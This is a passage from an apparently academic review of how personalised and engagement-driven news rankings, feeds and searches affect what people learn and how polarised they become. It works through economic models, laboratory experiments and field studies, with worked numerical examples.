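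Saeedi and colleagues' claim is also narrower than it may sound, because the common stream used for comparison maximises engagement too. A stricter comparison would be with an owner who published the accident figures on the first day. Ana and Ben would then have no wait, no error and no disagreement about whether the limit worked, and nobody could leave by chance before hearing the answer. Banning the owner from tailoring his stories would not give him a reason to publish the figures before the time that maximises engagement.

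## When tailoring echoes users and when it contradicts them

The owner who catered to Ben's bias told him first what he expected to hear, because Ben would wait for certainty and could get it nowhere else. Most real systems make money from smaller decisions, such as a click on a headline, another minute of scrolling or a like. Whether such a system echoes or contradicts its users depends on why they make those decisions, and a modest change in their reasons can switch it from echoing to contradicting.

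### Headlines that could change a vote

*Breaking echo chambers with personalized news* (Wu, 2022) models an aggregator, such as Google News, that earns money when a user clicks on a headline. Wu's example is about which of two parties is more competent, but its numbers also fit Ana, who thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the speed limit worked. Suppose she will vote on whether to keep the limit, and her payoff is 1 for a correct vote and 0 for a wrong one. If she reads nothing, she votes to keep it, and her expected payoff is 0.8.

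The aggregator carries stories from many outlets, half in favour of the limit and half against it. An outlet that favours the limit always reports success if the limit worked, but reports failure only one time in four if it failed. Outlets that oppose the limit are equally slanted the other way. So a report that goes against its outlet's leaning must be true.

Ana sees only whether a headline reads "worked" or "failed". She has to spend time clicking through to find out which kind of outlet wrote the story. The aggregator has no information about the truth and picks the headline based on her profile, so she can't learn anything about the limit from the headline alone.

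| Headline | Outlet behind it | Chance, by Ana's estimate | Her belief afterwards | Her vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked | Favours the limit | 84% | 0.76 | Yes |
| Worked | Opposes the limit | 16% | 1 | Yes |
| Failed | Opposes the limit | 96% | 0.83 | Yes |
| Failed | Favours the limit | 4% | 0 | No |

Whatever she finds behind the agreeing headline, she votes yes, so clicking on it is worth 0.80, the same as not clicking. The opposing headline is worth 0.84, because one time in twenty-five it saves her from a wrong vote. She will click on it if reading costs her less than 0.04, and the aggregator that wants her click will show it to her. (Wu's introduction prints slightly different chances, which would be right only if the headline were itself evidence. The values of 0.80 and 0.84 are correct.)

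Ana thinks the article whose headline agrees with her is four times as likely to contain proof, but she has little use for that proof because it would only confirm a vote she was going to cast anyway. Wu compares her to a health-conscious person who skips an article on the benefits of exercise because she already believes in them.

Wu proves the result for a much wider range of articles, and for users who lean towards an action instead of a belief. The main condition is that the strongest articles under a headline support that headline's side better than the weakest articles under the opposite one. This condition fails in one of Wu's counterexamples, where an undecided reader who clicks on a favourable headline may find an article so lukewarm that her belief drops to 0.34, whereas the most negative article under the unfavourable headline would lower it only to 0.43. Users then prefer the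 headline that agrees with them.

Ben, who starts with a belief of 0.2 that the limit worked, gets the headline "worked". If the limit did work, he finds proof one time in five. The other four times, he finds that the story came from an outlet that would have said so almost regardless of the truth, and his belief slips to 0.17. On average, his belief rises to 0.33 and Ana's to 0.83, so the gap between them falls from 0.60 to 0.50. Contradicting Ben moves him closer to the truth on average, although it usually makes him slightly more confident in his mistaken view.

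An aggregator without profiles would have to show everybody the same headline, so it would pick the one that suits the larger group. If most readers are like Ana, everyone sees "failed", and readers like Ben don't click because the story can't change their vote. The gap is then 0.63 if the limit worked and 0.47 if it failed, compared with 0.50 in both cases under tailoring. In this model, the minority learns something from tailored headlines that it would not learn from a common one, and tailoring slightly reduces disagreement on average.

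An aggregator that knows the truth can also win clicks from people who would otherwise ignore it. Suppose Ana clicks only if an article is worth at least 0.06 to her, so that she would normally click on neither headline. The aggregator always shows her "failed" if the limit failed, and shows it 58 per cent of the time if the limit worked. Seeing "failed" now lowers her belief that the limit worked to 0.7, which makes the article worth exactly 0.06, and she clicks. She expects this to happen two times in three. The rest of the time she sees "worked" and knows that it did.

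### The same reader choosing an outlet

Now suppose that Ana has to subscribe to one outlet before she sees any headline, with everything else unchanged. By her estimate, an outlet that favours the limit will report success 95 per cent of the time, which raises her belief to 0.84, and failure 5 per cent of the time, which changes her vote. This subscription is worth 0.85. An outlet that opposes the limit will report success 20 per cent of the time, which proves success to her, and failure 80 per cent of the time, which lowers her belief only to 0.75. She votes yes in both cases, so this subscription is worth 0.80. She therefore prefers the outlet that shares her bias.

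Wu takes this version from the economist Wing Suen (2004) and notes that Randall Calvert (1985) had described the same intuition. Ana wants the same article in both cases, even though the two results look contradictory. In that article, an outlet that wanted the limit to succeed admits that the limit failed. To read it, she picks the opposing headline when choosing among headlines and a like-minded outlet when choosing among outlets, since only a like-minded outlet can publish it.

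A preference for like-minded outlets does not necessarily increase polarisation either. If Ana and Ben each subscribe to the outlet that shares their bias and both allow for its slant, the gap between their average beliefs falls from 0.60 to 0.47, slightly lower than with the opposing headlines. The result would be different for readers who did not allow for the slant.

A user's goal matters as much as her options. If Ana wanted the best chance of learning the truth, whether or not it affected her vote, she would click on the headline that agrees with her, because it has a 16 per cent chance of giving her proof. Similarly, in Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro's 2006 theory of media bias, people judge a source as more accurate when it reports what they already believe, so a newspaper that wants a reputation for accuracy slants its reports towards its readers' views.

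Wu finds support for the difference between headlines and outlets in a 2016 study of web browsing by Seth Flaxman, Sharad Goel and Justin Rao. About 18 per cent of the political news that people reached through an aggregator came from the opposing side, compared with about 2.5 per cent when they went directly to a news site. The difference is in the direction Wu predicts but much smaller, since the model taken literally has the aggregator showing people only opposing headlines. An aggregator also carries more outlets than any one site, which would widen the mix whatever headlines people preferred. And in the experiment in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, people clicked more on items that matched their politics. Wu doesn't extend the prediction to social media, where users choose whom to follow much as Ana chose an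 outlet.

### Feeds that spare users disagreement

Many people open a feed with no decision to make. Risco and Lleonart-Anguix (2025) model users who dislike disagreement, some of whom scroll from habit. In their model, the ranking that maximises engagement puts people similar to the user first, and habitual users' learning stalls as the platform grows. A small example with invented numbers shows how both can happen.

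Suppose that after reading the post in position $i$, Ana scrolls on with probability $s_i$, which is higher the closer the post's author is to her own views. The average number of posts she reads is

$$1+s_1+s_1s_2+s_1s_2s_3+\dots$$

Swapping two neighbouring posts changes only one term, the one that contains the earlier post's probability but not the later one's. That term is larger if the more agreeable post comes first, so the platform can keep gaining from such swaps until it has sorted the whole feed by similarity. With three posts whose probabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, Ana reads 2.53 posts on average if the most similar author comes first and 1.68 if the order is reversed.

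To see what she learns, suppose each user has her own estimate of how many accidents the limit prevented, and posts it. Every estimate is the truth plus an error with variance $\sigma^2$. People who think alike have often read the same things, so their errors overlap. If $m$ estimates all have the same correlation $\rho$ with one another, their average has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\left[\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\right]$$

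Averaging ten estimates cuts the variance by 90 per cent when $\rho$ is 0, but by almost nothing when $\rho$ is close to 1, because the estimates are then nearly identical.

Suppose Ana reads nine posts every evening from habit, and her errors have a correlation of $1-r/n$ with those of the person ranked $r$-th in similarity to her among $n$ others. Her average correlation with the nine most similar people is then $1-5/n$. The table is calculated as if each of the nine had exactly this correlation with Ana and with one another.

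| Other users | Average correlation with the nine nearest | Reduction in Ana's error variance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.75 | 22.5% |
| 200 | 0.975 | 2.3% |
| 2,000 | 0.998 | 0.2% |

As the platform gains members, it is more likely to find someone almost exactly like Ana. A reader who had come to learn would notice that posts from someone so similar told her nothing new and leave, so the platform would have to show her something less familiar. Habitual readers stay anyway, so the platform has no reason to do this for them.

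Risco and Lleonart-Anguix also consider a chronological feed and one that inserts an opposing view. In the example, nine posts in chronological order come from people of every kind, with an average correlation of about 0.5. They cut Ana's error variance by about 45 per cent, however large the platform is. But users who aren't scrolling from habit read fewer posts when they see more disagreement. Suppose Ana reads 20 posts when similar people come first and only five in chronological order. With 25 other users, the similar-first feed cuts her error variance by 40 per cent and the chronological feed by 42. With 2,000, the similar-first feed cuts it by only 0.5 per cent, while the chronological feed still cuts it by 42. Someone comparing the feeds on a small network could therefore miss the problem.

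Inserting a single post can work surprisingly well. If the large platform replaces one of the nine near-copies with a post from somebody whose errors are unrelated to Ana's, she has in effect two independent estimates. Her error variance then falls by about half if she counts the eight remaining near-copies and her own view as one opinion, but by only 18 per cent if she gives all ten estimates equal weight. The platform loses least by putting the new post last, where habitual scrollers will reach it but many others won't.

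### News for voters who tire of it

Hu and colleagues' voters, who want help with a decision but find news tiring, fall somewhere between these cases. Their personalised news mostly backs their own party, with a rare strong signal for the other. If the effort rises with the variance of the signal, which is one of the paper's examples, the exact size of this asymmetry follows from the model. Let the right-wing candidate's advantage in fitness be either $1$ or $-1$, with equal probability. Let $d$ be the advantage he needs before a left-wing voter would prefer him despite his policies, and $\lambda$ the cost of attention. The signal that attracts the most attention moves her estimate of his advantage to one of two values:

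$$\frac{1}{2\lambda}\qquad\text{or}\qquad-\left(\frac{1}{2\lambda}-2d\right)$$

With $\lambda=1$ and $d=0.1$, these are $0.5$ and $-0.3$. A left-wing voter starts with a probability of 0.5 that the right-wing candidate is fitter, and moves to 0.35 in five cases out of eight and to 0.75 in the other three. A right-wing voter gets the mirror image. If their signals are independent given the true state, their beliefs differ by 0.21 on average, whereas a broadcast would move everyone together to 0.32 or 0.68. Over many elections, though, neither side's news would systematically favour its own candidate.

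Hu and colleagues cite Flaxman, Goel and Rao too, for the finding that aggregators reinforce people's leanings but also strengthen their opinions when they support the other party's candidate. So the same browsing data are used to support both a model in which aggregators contradict users and one in which they mostly agree with them. A higher share of opposing news is consistent with both models. Telling them apart would require knowing whether aggregators usually recommend opposing stories or do so only as an exception.

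### Rankings built from other people's clicks

In the models so far, the system chooses what each user sees based on her expected reaction. Search engines and social networks also rank items by what earlier users clicked on, so one person's choice changes what the next person finds. *Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)* (Germano and Sobbrio, 2018) studies this process for a yes-or-no question, such as whether to vaccinate a child. People search one after another. Each tends to click on websites that rank highly, that match her own hunch, or that report what she takes to be the majority view among websites. Each click moves the website slightly higher in the ranking for the next person.

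Such a ranking favours views that few websites hold. Suppose there are twenty websites and searchers' hunches are right 55 per cent of the time. Everyone recognises the majority view, and a searcher whose hunch conflicts with it gives the hunch a weight of 0.33 and the majority a weight of 0.67. If one website is wrong, it gets 15 per cent of the clicks when the order is random, but eventually gets 38 per cent under a popularity ranking. Everyone who wants the minority view clicks on that one site, which pushes it up the list, while clicks for the majority view are spread over nineteen. Two wrong websites would together get only 29 per cent, three would get 14, and four or more would get almost none. Everyone sees the same ranking in this example, so tailoring doesn't cause the effect.

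Personalisation makes each searcher's ranking depend more on the clicks of people like her. Whether that helps depends on how useful everyone else's clicks would have been to her. When searchers' hunches are fairly accurate and their preference for like-minded news is weak, earlier clicks tend to lead later searchers to the truth, and personalisation reduces this benefit. When clicks are misleading, a random order may do better than any click-based ranking, personalised or uniform. Germano and Sobbrio conclude that for factual questions a personalised ranking is often worse than either the uniform ranking or the random order, though not necessarily both. It can also send fairly similar people to different websites and so polarise their beliefs.

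The searchers in this model draw no conclusions from the order of the search results. People who could watch the ranking change and understood why would probably learn the truth eventually. The finding also doesn't apply to matters of taste. Someone looking for a restaurant is better off with a ranking based on the clicks of people who like the same food.

*Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) adapts this model to social media, where users can like or share an item after clicking on it. The question now has a numerical answer, such as the net benefit of a vaccine, and both users and news items have positions spread around the truth in a bell curve. Most users prefer to click on items from their own side. A click adds 1 to an item's popularity, and a click followed by a like or share adds $1+\eta$, so $\eta$ is the extra weight the platform gives to active engagement.

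The crucial assumption is about who likes and shares. In the simplest version of the formula, a user whose position is $z$ standard deviations from the centre is willing to do so with probability

$$1-e^{-z^2/2}$$

This is 12 per cent for someone half a standard deviation from the mean, 39 per cent at one and 86 per cent at two. Even a willing user endorses only items close to her own position. When $\eta$ is large, the items that committed people on each side endorse therefore rise to the top, and moderate users click on them because of their rank. In a simulation, raising $\eta$ from 0 to 100 increased the average distance between clicked items and the truth from 2.4 to 3.6, and the distance between the two sides' clicked items from 1.8 to 2.8.

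If everyone is equally willing to like and share, the result reverses. Most users are near the truth, so their likes move accurate items up the list, and the same increase in $\eta$ lowers the two distances to 1.7 and 1.3. Germano and colleagues suggest that this describes restaurant reviews and other non-political subjects. For political news, they point to Facebook data in which the most shared stories came disproportionately from both ends of the political spectrum. Everyone sees the same list throughout, so none of these effects come from tailoring.

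A tailored ranking gives less weight to clicks and likes from users on the other side. This increases engagement and widens the gap between what the two sides read, even when everyone is equally willing to share. It barely changes the average distance between what users read and the truth. Suppose the truth is 0, and a left-wing and a right-wing user each read one item at $-2$ and one at $2$. After personalisation, the left-wing user reads two items at $-2$ and the right-wing user reads two at $2$. Every item they read is still 2 away from the truth, but the gap between the average positions of what they read has grown from 0 to 4.

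Germano and colleagues describe this as more polarisation with no more misinformation. That is correct for their measures, which cover what people click on, but it may understate the harm to learning. Personalisation stops a user from averaging the two opposing items, which would have given her the right answer. If users' beliefs follow what they read, tailoring leaves both users worse informed even though no item becomes less accurate.

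### What happened after Facebook changed its ranking

In January 2018, Facebook's "Meaningful Social Interactions" update began giving more weight to comments, shares and reactions. Germano and colleagues treat the update as an increase in $\eta$ and look for its effects in surveys from Italy and the United States. They compare the change over time among people exposed to Facebook with the change among people less exposed or not exposed.

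The Italian data come from 26,558 interviews between June 2017 and June 2018. Before the update, 36 per cent of respondents placed themselves outside the centre, centre-left and centre-right. Afterwards, this share rose by 4.6 percentage points more among people who used the internet to form political opinions than among those who didn't. The difference appeared only from the third month. Affective polarisation also rose more among internet users. The increase is given as about 0.9 of a standard deviation in the article's text, but the estimates in its table imply about 0.12, which is a small effect.

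The American data come from 11,234 responses to Pew Research Center surveys between 2016 and 2019. Facebook users are identified directly and can be compared with users of other social media. The share calling themselves "very liberal" or "very conservative", which had been 19 per cent overall, rose by 4 to 7 percentage points more among Facebook users than among users of other social media, depending on the statistical controls.

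These results fit the model, but they are weak evidence about tailoring. The update also made rankings more personal by reducing the weight of interactions between people who weren't friends, and the survey data can't be used to separate the effects of the two changes. The Italian survey included no questions about Facebook, and a general election campaign was under way when the update arrived. The estimates hold when the interviews from January to March are excluded, but a campaign can have lasting effects on people who follow politics online. The American surveys were too irregular to check closely whether the two groups had been following the same trend beforehand. Both surveys measured people's political positions, not their factual beliefs, so they provide no evidence about learning.

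The table compares each form of tailoring with the same kind of system without it, except in two rows. The row on subscriptions uses readers' starting beliefs as the baseline, and the row on disagreement uses a chronological feed.

| Assumption about users | Direction of tailoring | Effect on learning | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| They click only if an article could change their decision | Against their bias | Better, mainly for the minority | Slightly lower on average |
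| They subscribe to an outlet for the same reason | Towards their bias | Better, if they allow for the slant | Lower, if they allow for the slant |
| They dislike disagreement, and some scroll from habit | Towards people like them | Stalls for habitual users on large platforms | Existing disagreement persists |
| They want voting advice but find news tiring | Usually towards their party, occasionally strongly against it | Better | Higher, because a broadcast would have kept beliefs together |
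| They search for facts and favour high-ranking, like-minded sites | Towards the clicks of similar people | Often worse than a common or a random ranking | Can rise, even between similar people |
| They click on their own side's posts, and extreme users share most | Towards their own side | Items no less accurate, but more one-sided | Higher, measured by what each side reads |

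## Laboratory experiments on belief and learning under tailored information

Models of tailoring reach different conclusions largely because they make different assumptions about users, and surveys taken around a change at Facebook can't show which assumptions hold. In a laboratory experiment, researchers control what each participant sees and can ask about their beliefs before and after. However, the feeds are short and artificial, and participants read them because they are paid to.

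### Five rankings of the same posts

Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024), in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, built a miniature social network in two stages. They began with 72 short posts paraphrased from real ones, twelve on each of six topics, half for a claim and half against it. About 500 Americans upvoted, downvoted or passed on each post. The chance of an upvote was 57 per cent if a post agreed with the reader's view and 24 per cent if it didn't. Posts that a classifier rated as more toxic received more votes, upvotes and downvotes combined.

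Another 995 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, then rated their belief on each topic from 0 to 100, read three of the twelve posts and rated their belief again. Burton and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of five rankings.

| Ranking | The three posts a participant saw on each topic |
|---|---|
| Random | Any three |
| Common engagement-based | Those with the most votes, up and down together |
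| Personalised engagement-based | Those with the most upvotes from her own political side |
| Bridging-based | Those with the most even balance of liberal and conservative upvotes |
| Intelligence-based | Those with the most upvotes from the other side and passes from her own |

*Bridging-based ranking*, which Aviv Ovadya proposed in 2022, promotes content that people on both sides of a divide approve of. X already uses a version of it to decide which reader-written notes to attach to posts. *Intelligence-based ranking*, Burton's own proposal, promotes content likely to change people's beliefs in ways that make the group's combined judgement more accurate, ideally before anyone knows the right answer. The experiment roughly approximates this with a rule that, like personalised engagement-based ranking, tailors the feed to the reader's politics, but favours what the other side likes. A post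 that conservatives like and liberals ignore might contain a fact that liberals would otherwise miss.

Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. The other three were forecasts, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. Burton and colleagues measured accuracy on the forecasts, and measured consensus on the opinion topics by the change in the variance of beliefs. So when they report that a feed left people more polarised and less accurate, the two results come from different topics.

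They measured accuracy both for the group's average forecast and for individuals. If $B_i$ is one person's belief, $\bar B$ the group's average and $T$ the truth (0 or 100), the two measures are related by

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (B_i-T)^2=(\bar B-T)^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (B_i-\bar B)^2$$

The average individual squared error equals the squared error of the group's average forecast plus the variance of the individual forecasts. A feed can therefore reduce the average individual error just by moving people's forecasts closer together. Suppose one person gives an event an 80% chance, another gives it 40%, and the event happens. Their average squared error, in squared percentage points, is 2,000. If both move to 60% beforehand, it falls to 1,600, although their average forecast is no better. If both move to 50%, they agree, but the error rises to 2,500.

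To compare the rankings, Burton and colleagues drew 10,000 groups of 100 people from each condition and calculated how often a group from one condition did better than a group from another. If two rankings were equally good, the figure would be 50 per cent.

| Compared with | Bridging-based gave more consensus | Intelligence-based gave better group forecasts | Intelligence-based gave better individual forecasts |
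|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised engagement-based | 65% | 60% | 72% |
| Common engagement-based | 38% | 17% | 25% |
| Random | 35% | 67% | 80% |
| Bridging-based | | 57% | 59% |
| Intelligence-based | 33% | | |

The personalised engagement-based feed ranked last on all three measures, although its readers gave it the most upvotes and rated its posts the most insightful. Readers' approval therefore does not reliably indicate how a feed affects their beliefs.

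The alternatives had mixed results. Bridging produced more consensus than the personalised engagement-based feed, but less than three random posts. It may have done worse than random posts because the experiment's rule rewards balance rather than popularity, so a post with three upvotes from each side would outrank one with 100 from liberals and 90 from conservatives. The intelligence-based ranking led to the second-best forecasts, well behind the common engagement-based ranking. However, readers of that common feed found its posts the least civil and the most emotional.

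Comparing the two engagement-based rankings nearly isolates the effect of tailoring, and the common feed did better. But the rankings also count engagement differently. Downvotes raise a post in the common ranking, while the personalised ranking counts only upvotes from the reader's own side. A post that liberals loved and conservatives hated could therefore reach conservatives through the common feed. The common feed's advantage may come from counting downvotes rather than from showing everyone the same posts. A cleaner test would have shown everyone the posts with the most upvotes overall.

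The effects that Burton and colleagues describe as large are large only for groups. The average belief of 100 people varies far less than one person's belief, so a small shift looks large relative to that variation. On individual accuracy, the standardised difference between the intelligence-based and personalised engagement-based feeds is 0.82 for groups but, by a rough calculation, only about 0.06 for individuals. The groups also overlapped heavily, because each condition had only about 200 people to draw from. On a single topic, even a figure of 80 per cent would correspond to a difference of less than one standard error, which could easily be chance.

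These percentages are averages over three topics, and the results varied widely between topics. Accuracy was measured on only three forecasts, for which the common feed used nine posts in total, so the choice of posts may partly explain its success. The 2026 version of the paper draws the same conclusions. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form*, Lorenz-Spreen says that the team deliberately tested highly simplified algorithms and is still at the very beginning.

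### Rankings that change with every click

In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, Jacopo D'Ignazi and colleagues let each reader's clicks change what later readers saw, whereas Burton and colleagues had fixed their rankings in advance. Participants saw a list of ten articles about the same event, two from each of five political positions from extreme left to extreme right. They clicked on one article and said whether they would like or share it.

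The lists put the most popular articles first. In the ranking for a given group of readers (left, centre or right), a click adds the following to an article's popularity:

$$(1-\lambda o)(1+\eta h)$$

Here $o$ is 1 if the person who clicked belongs to another group and 0 otherwise, and $h$ is 1 if she also likes or shares the article. The *personalisation weight* $\lambda$ sets how much each group's list discounts clicks from other groups, and the *engagement weight* $\eta$ is the same bonus as in Germano and colleagues' model. When both are zero, every click counts once in a single common list. When $\lambda=1$ and $\eta=100$, a right-wing reader who clicks on an article and shares it adds 101 points to it in the right's list and none in the other two.

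D'Ignazi and colleagues first measured how 432 people clicked on, liked and shared articles listed in random order. Readers were 1.09 times as likely to click on an article as on the one below it, so position alone made them about twice as likely to click on the top article as on the tenth. About half the readers at either extreme liked or shared what they had clicked on, compared with 30 to 40 per cent of the others.

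In the main experiment, 1,534 people used lists that changed in response to their clicks. The topics were gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. For each topic, three separate lists ran with the weights $\lambda$ and $\eta$ both set to zero, and three more ran with $\lambda=1$ and $\eta=100$. Each list received about 250 clicks.

With both weights on, people clicked on articles further from the political centre for all four topics, though the difference for climate change wasn't statistically significant. The gap between what left-wing and right-wing readers clicked on grew for every topic except gender. Clicks on extreme articles from a reader's own side rose by about 20 per cent, mostly replacing clicks on centrist articles. In the common list, centrist articles had an average position of 2.4 and extreme-right ones 7.7. In the list for right-wing readers, extreme-right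 articles rose to 3.2 and centrist ones fell to 5.5.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the number of participants suggests, because clicks on the same list influence one another. If each list counts as one observation, each topic compares only three lists with three others, too few for the test to give a p-value below 0.05 whatever the results. The pattern does hold when blocks of 10 to 50 consecutive clicks count as single observations.

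The experiment turned both weights on together, so it can't separate their effects. D'Ignazi and colleagues used simulations based on the habits they had measured to separate them. Across topics and settings, the simulated results correlated with the experimental ones at 0.88. In the simulations, raising either weight made clicks more extreme and more polarised, and personalisation had the larger effect on polarisation.

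The simulations don't show that the engagement weight is mainly responsible for extremism, even though extreme readers share the most. Personalisation alone produced about as much extremism as the engagement weight alone for gender and vaccination, and more for immigration and climate change. Personalisation had a stronger effect here than in Germano and colleagues' model, where it hardly changed how far the average item was from the truth. This may be because their model puts most users near the centre, while the participants in the experiment were concentrated towards the extremes. If a list ignores centrists' clicks, what these participants see depends on the clicks of other extreme readers.

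### Searches that contain their own answer

A search engine that returns the same results to everyone who types the same words can still show Ana and Ben different articles, because they may word their searches differently. Ana might type "lower speed limit fewer accidents" and Ben "speed limits don't work".

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In one, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, including caffeine and nuclear energy, and wrote a search term for each. Their terms leaned modestly towards their beliefs, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.24. Depending on the topic, only 9 to 34 per cent of the terms leaned either way. The correlation was higher, at 0.34, when people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8 per cent of them said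 they had wanted to confirm what they believed, so the lean seems to be mostly unintentional.

Leung and Urminsky then randomly assigned 1,658 people to search Google for one of two opposing phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the two groups' beliefs differed in the direction of the phrase on all six topics, by between 0.29 standard deviations (crime rates) and 1.39 (nuclear energy). ChatGPT's answers to questions with similarly opposed wording also shifted beliefs in the direction of the wording. To check that the phrase itself wasn't responsible, they gave 251 people identical results under different phrases about caffeine, and found no difference.

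These effects occur when everyone uses a slanted phrase, which most people don't do on their own. A study of 751 people searching for the health effects of caffeine gives a better idea of the ordinary effect, because it measured beliefs before and after the search. Half the participants used their own search terms, while the other half all searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks". A one-point difference between two people's initial beliefs predicted a difference of 0.64 points afterwards if they had used their own terms, and 0.55 if they had used the shared phrase.

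Two people who started two points apart would therefore end about 1.28 points apart after their own searches and 1.10 after the common search. Disagreement shrank in both cases, although part of this may be a statistical artefact, since unusually high or low ratings tend to move towards the average when people rate something again. On this evidence, people's own search terms slow convergence rather than drive people apart. The slant of the terms accounts for only 0.045, or about 7 per cent, of the 0.64 link between earlier and later beliefs.

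Slanted search results can affect what people do. Leung and Urminsky had 346 students in the Netherlands search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, then offered them an energy drink to take home. Fifty-two per cent of those who had searched for benefits chose the caffeinated version, compared with 36 per cent of those who had searched for risks.

Asking people to correct for the problem themselves didn't work very well. In a study of only 130 people, running a second search of their own didn't weaken the link between earlier and later beliefs. In another study, 431 people searched for either benefits or risks, and some first considered how the opposite search might have changed their minds. Considering the opposite search cut the difference between the two groups' beliefs from 1.67 points to 0.87.

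Changing the search results was more promising. In one study, 770 people used a custom search engine to find out how thinking ability changes with age. Some saw results for their own terms, and others saw a mixture of positive and negative results. Those who saw the mixture ended up with a more favourable view of ageing (3.88 versus 3.28) and found their results just as useful and relevant. In a smaller study on caffeine, alternating results for the person's own term with results for a broad one had a similar effect.

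Leung and Urminsky conclude that broader results help people update their beliefs. But these two studies compare only average beliefs after the search. A higher average shows that the results changed some minds, but it doesn't show whether people ended up closer to one another or to the truth. The study of 751 people is better evidence on convergence, and its effect was small. Leung and Urminsky also expect broader results to help less on politically charged topics, where people may dismiss information they don't like.

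### Learners with no bias to cater to

Unlike Ana, Ben and the people searching for caffeine, the participants in *Algorithmic personalization of information can cause inaccurate generalization and overconfidence* (Bahg, Sloutsky and Turner, 2025) could not have had an opinion on the subject beforehand. They learned to sort imaginary aliens into eight categories. Each alien had six features, such as brightness and curvature, hidden behind grey boxes that the learner could click to open. After studying 128 aliens, participants sorted new ones and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10.

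A control group saw every category equally often and was told to open every box. A second group, the active learners, chose which category to study next. For three other groups, an algorithm modelled on YouTube's recommendations chose the aliens. In one of these groups, the algorithm also opened the boxes in the order that suited the learner's past habits. The main analysis covers 200 people, with 20 in each of the five groups under each of two arrangements of the categories.

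The algorithm kept a profile of how likely each learner was to look at each feature, starting at 0.5. After a learner had opened a feature's box $k$ times in $n$ aliens, the estimate was

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

Someone who had looked at brightness in nine of the first ten aliens and at curvature in one would have estimates of 0.83 and 0.17. From this profile, the algorithm predicted how many boxes she would open for each of 32 aliens. It kept the 12 with the highest predictions and picked one of them at random, weighted towards the higher predictions. It therefore maximised clicks without taking into account what she learned.

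Of the 120 learners in the personalised groups, 109 never saw at least one of the eight categories. They also opened fewer boxes than the other participants. In the test, their pattern of mistakes was further from perfect sorting than the control group's. Bahg and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which show how many times better the data fit a real difference than no difference. The factors ranged from about 4 to 30, but for the percentage of correct answers they were only about 1.4 to 10, mostly at the lower end.

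Learners in the personalised groups were often confident when they were wrong, especially about aliens from categories they had rarely or never seen. According to The Debrief's *Personalization Algorithms Are Quietly Changing How Your Brain Learns, New Study Warns*, their confidence rose for completely unfamiliar categories. They usually assigned aliens from these categories to a familiar one rather than guessing that they belonged to a category they hadn't met. In an earlier conference paper, *The effects of personalization on category learning*, Bahg, Day and colleagues suggest that learners assume the features they haven't looked at resemble the ones they have.

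This is much like selection neglect. Because the learners had no initial opinions, the experiment shows that an engagement-driven system can leave people with mistaken beliefs without catering to an existing bias. Two learners who began by clicking on different features might even come to disagree about aliens they'd had no views on, though Bahg and colleagues didn't test this.

The control group is a demanding comparison because it had a balanced sample and instructions to look at everything. In terms of Ana and Ben's app, it is closer to full disclosure than to a common stream designed for engagement. A single sequence of aliens chosen to maximise the average learner's clicks might have hidden some categories from everybody. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of tailoring information and selecting it for clicks.

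The active learners provide limited evidence here. They chose their own categories, covered all eight fairly evenly and did about as well as the control group, so giving learners a choice does not necessarily harm their learning. But they differed from the personalised groups in two ways: no algorithm chose for them, and they knew there were eight categories.

Other results were less clear. When participants judged whether two aliens came from the same category, Bahg and colleagues found no convincing difference between the groups. They also tried a third arrangement of the categories, but even the control group kept confusing neighbouring categories. Dolan (2025), in *Personalization algorithms create an illusion of competence, study finds*, adds that the artificial task lacked the meaning and emotion of real content, and that Bahg and colleagues suggest repeating it with news or educational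 tools.

### Matching the experiments to the theory

The four experiments test different mechanisms, and each fixed how much its participants would read.

| Experiment | Mechanism it tests | What each participant read |
|---|---|---|
| Burton and colleagues | Tailoring towards a user's political side or against it | Three posts on each topic |
| D'Ignazi and colleagues | Popularity rankings that respond to partisan clicks and shares | One article on each topic |
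| Leung and Urminsky | Users who select one-sided information by how they phrase a search | Usually one set of results |
| Bahg and colleagues | Narrow samples that learners mistake for complete ones | 128 aliens |

Burton and colleagues' result fits Wu's argument that the direction of tailoring matters. Both of their tailored feeds were based on the reader's politics, and the one that favoured the other side did better. The result doesn't test Wu's explanation that readers choose an opposing headline because it might change their decision, since Burton's participants couldn't choose their posts and had no decision to make.

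None of the experiments measures how long people take to learn when they are free to leave, which is the central question in the models of Saeedi and colleagues and of Hébert and Zhong. A participant who must read three posts or study 128 aliens can't leave when information is delayed, and the researchers have no reason to withhold any.

An experiment to test those models would need to pay participants for a correct answer, deduct some of the money for every minute they wait, and let them stop whenever they like. One group would receive news timed to suit each person's initial belief, and another would receive a common stream also designed to keep people waiting. The researchers would record when each person stopped and what they believed then. Asking participants for their beliefs during the quiet periods would also show whether they treat silence as evidence.

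## Field experiments that switch personalised ranking on or off

Field experiments, unlike laboratory experiments, change the feeds people already use, usually for weeks. In the most common design, researchers randomly assign users to either the platform's personalised feed or a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts they follow, newest first.

### Turning X's algorithm on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran such an experiment in the summer of 2023. X users could choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one, which reorders posts and adds some from accounts the user doesn't follow. The researchers could therefore pay people to use one feed or the other without the company's help.

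Researchers recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month and randomly assigned each to a feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who completed the final survey, 85 per cent said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

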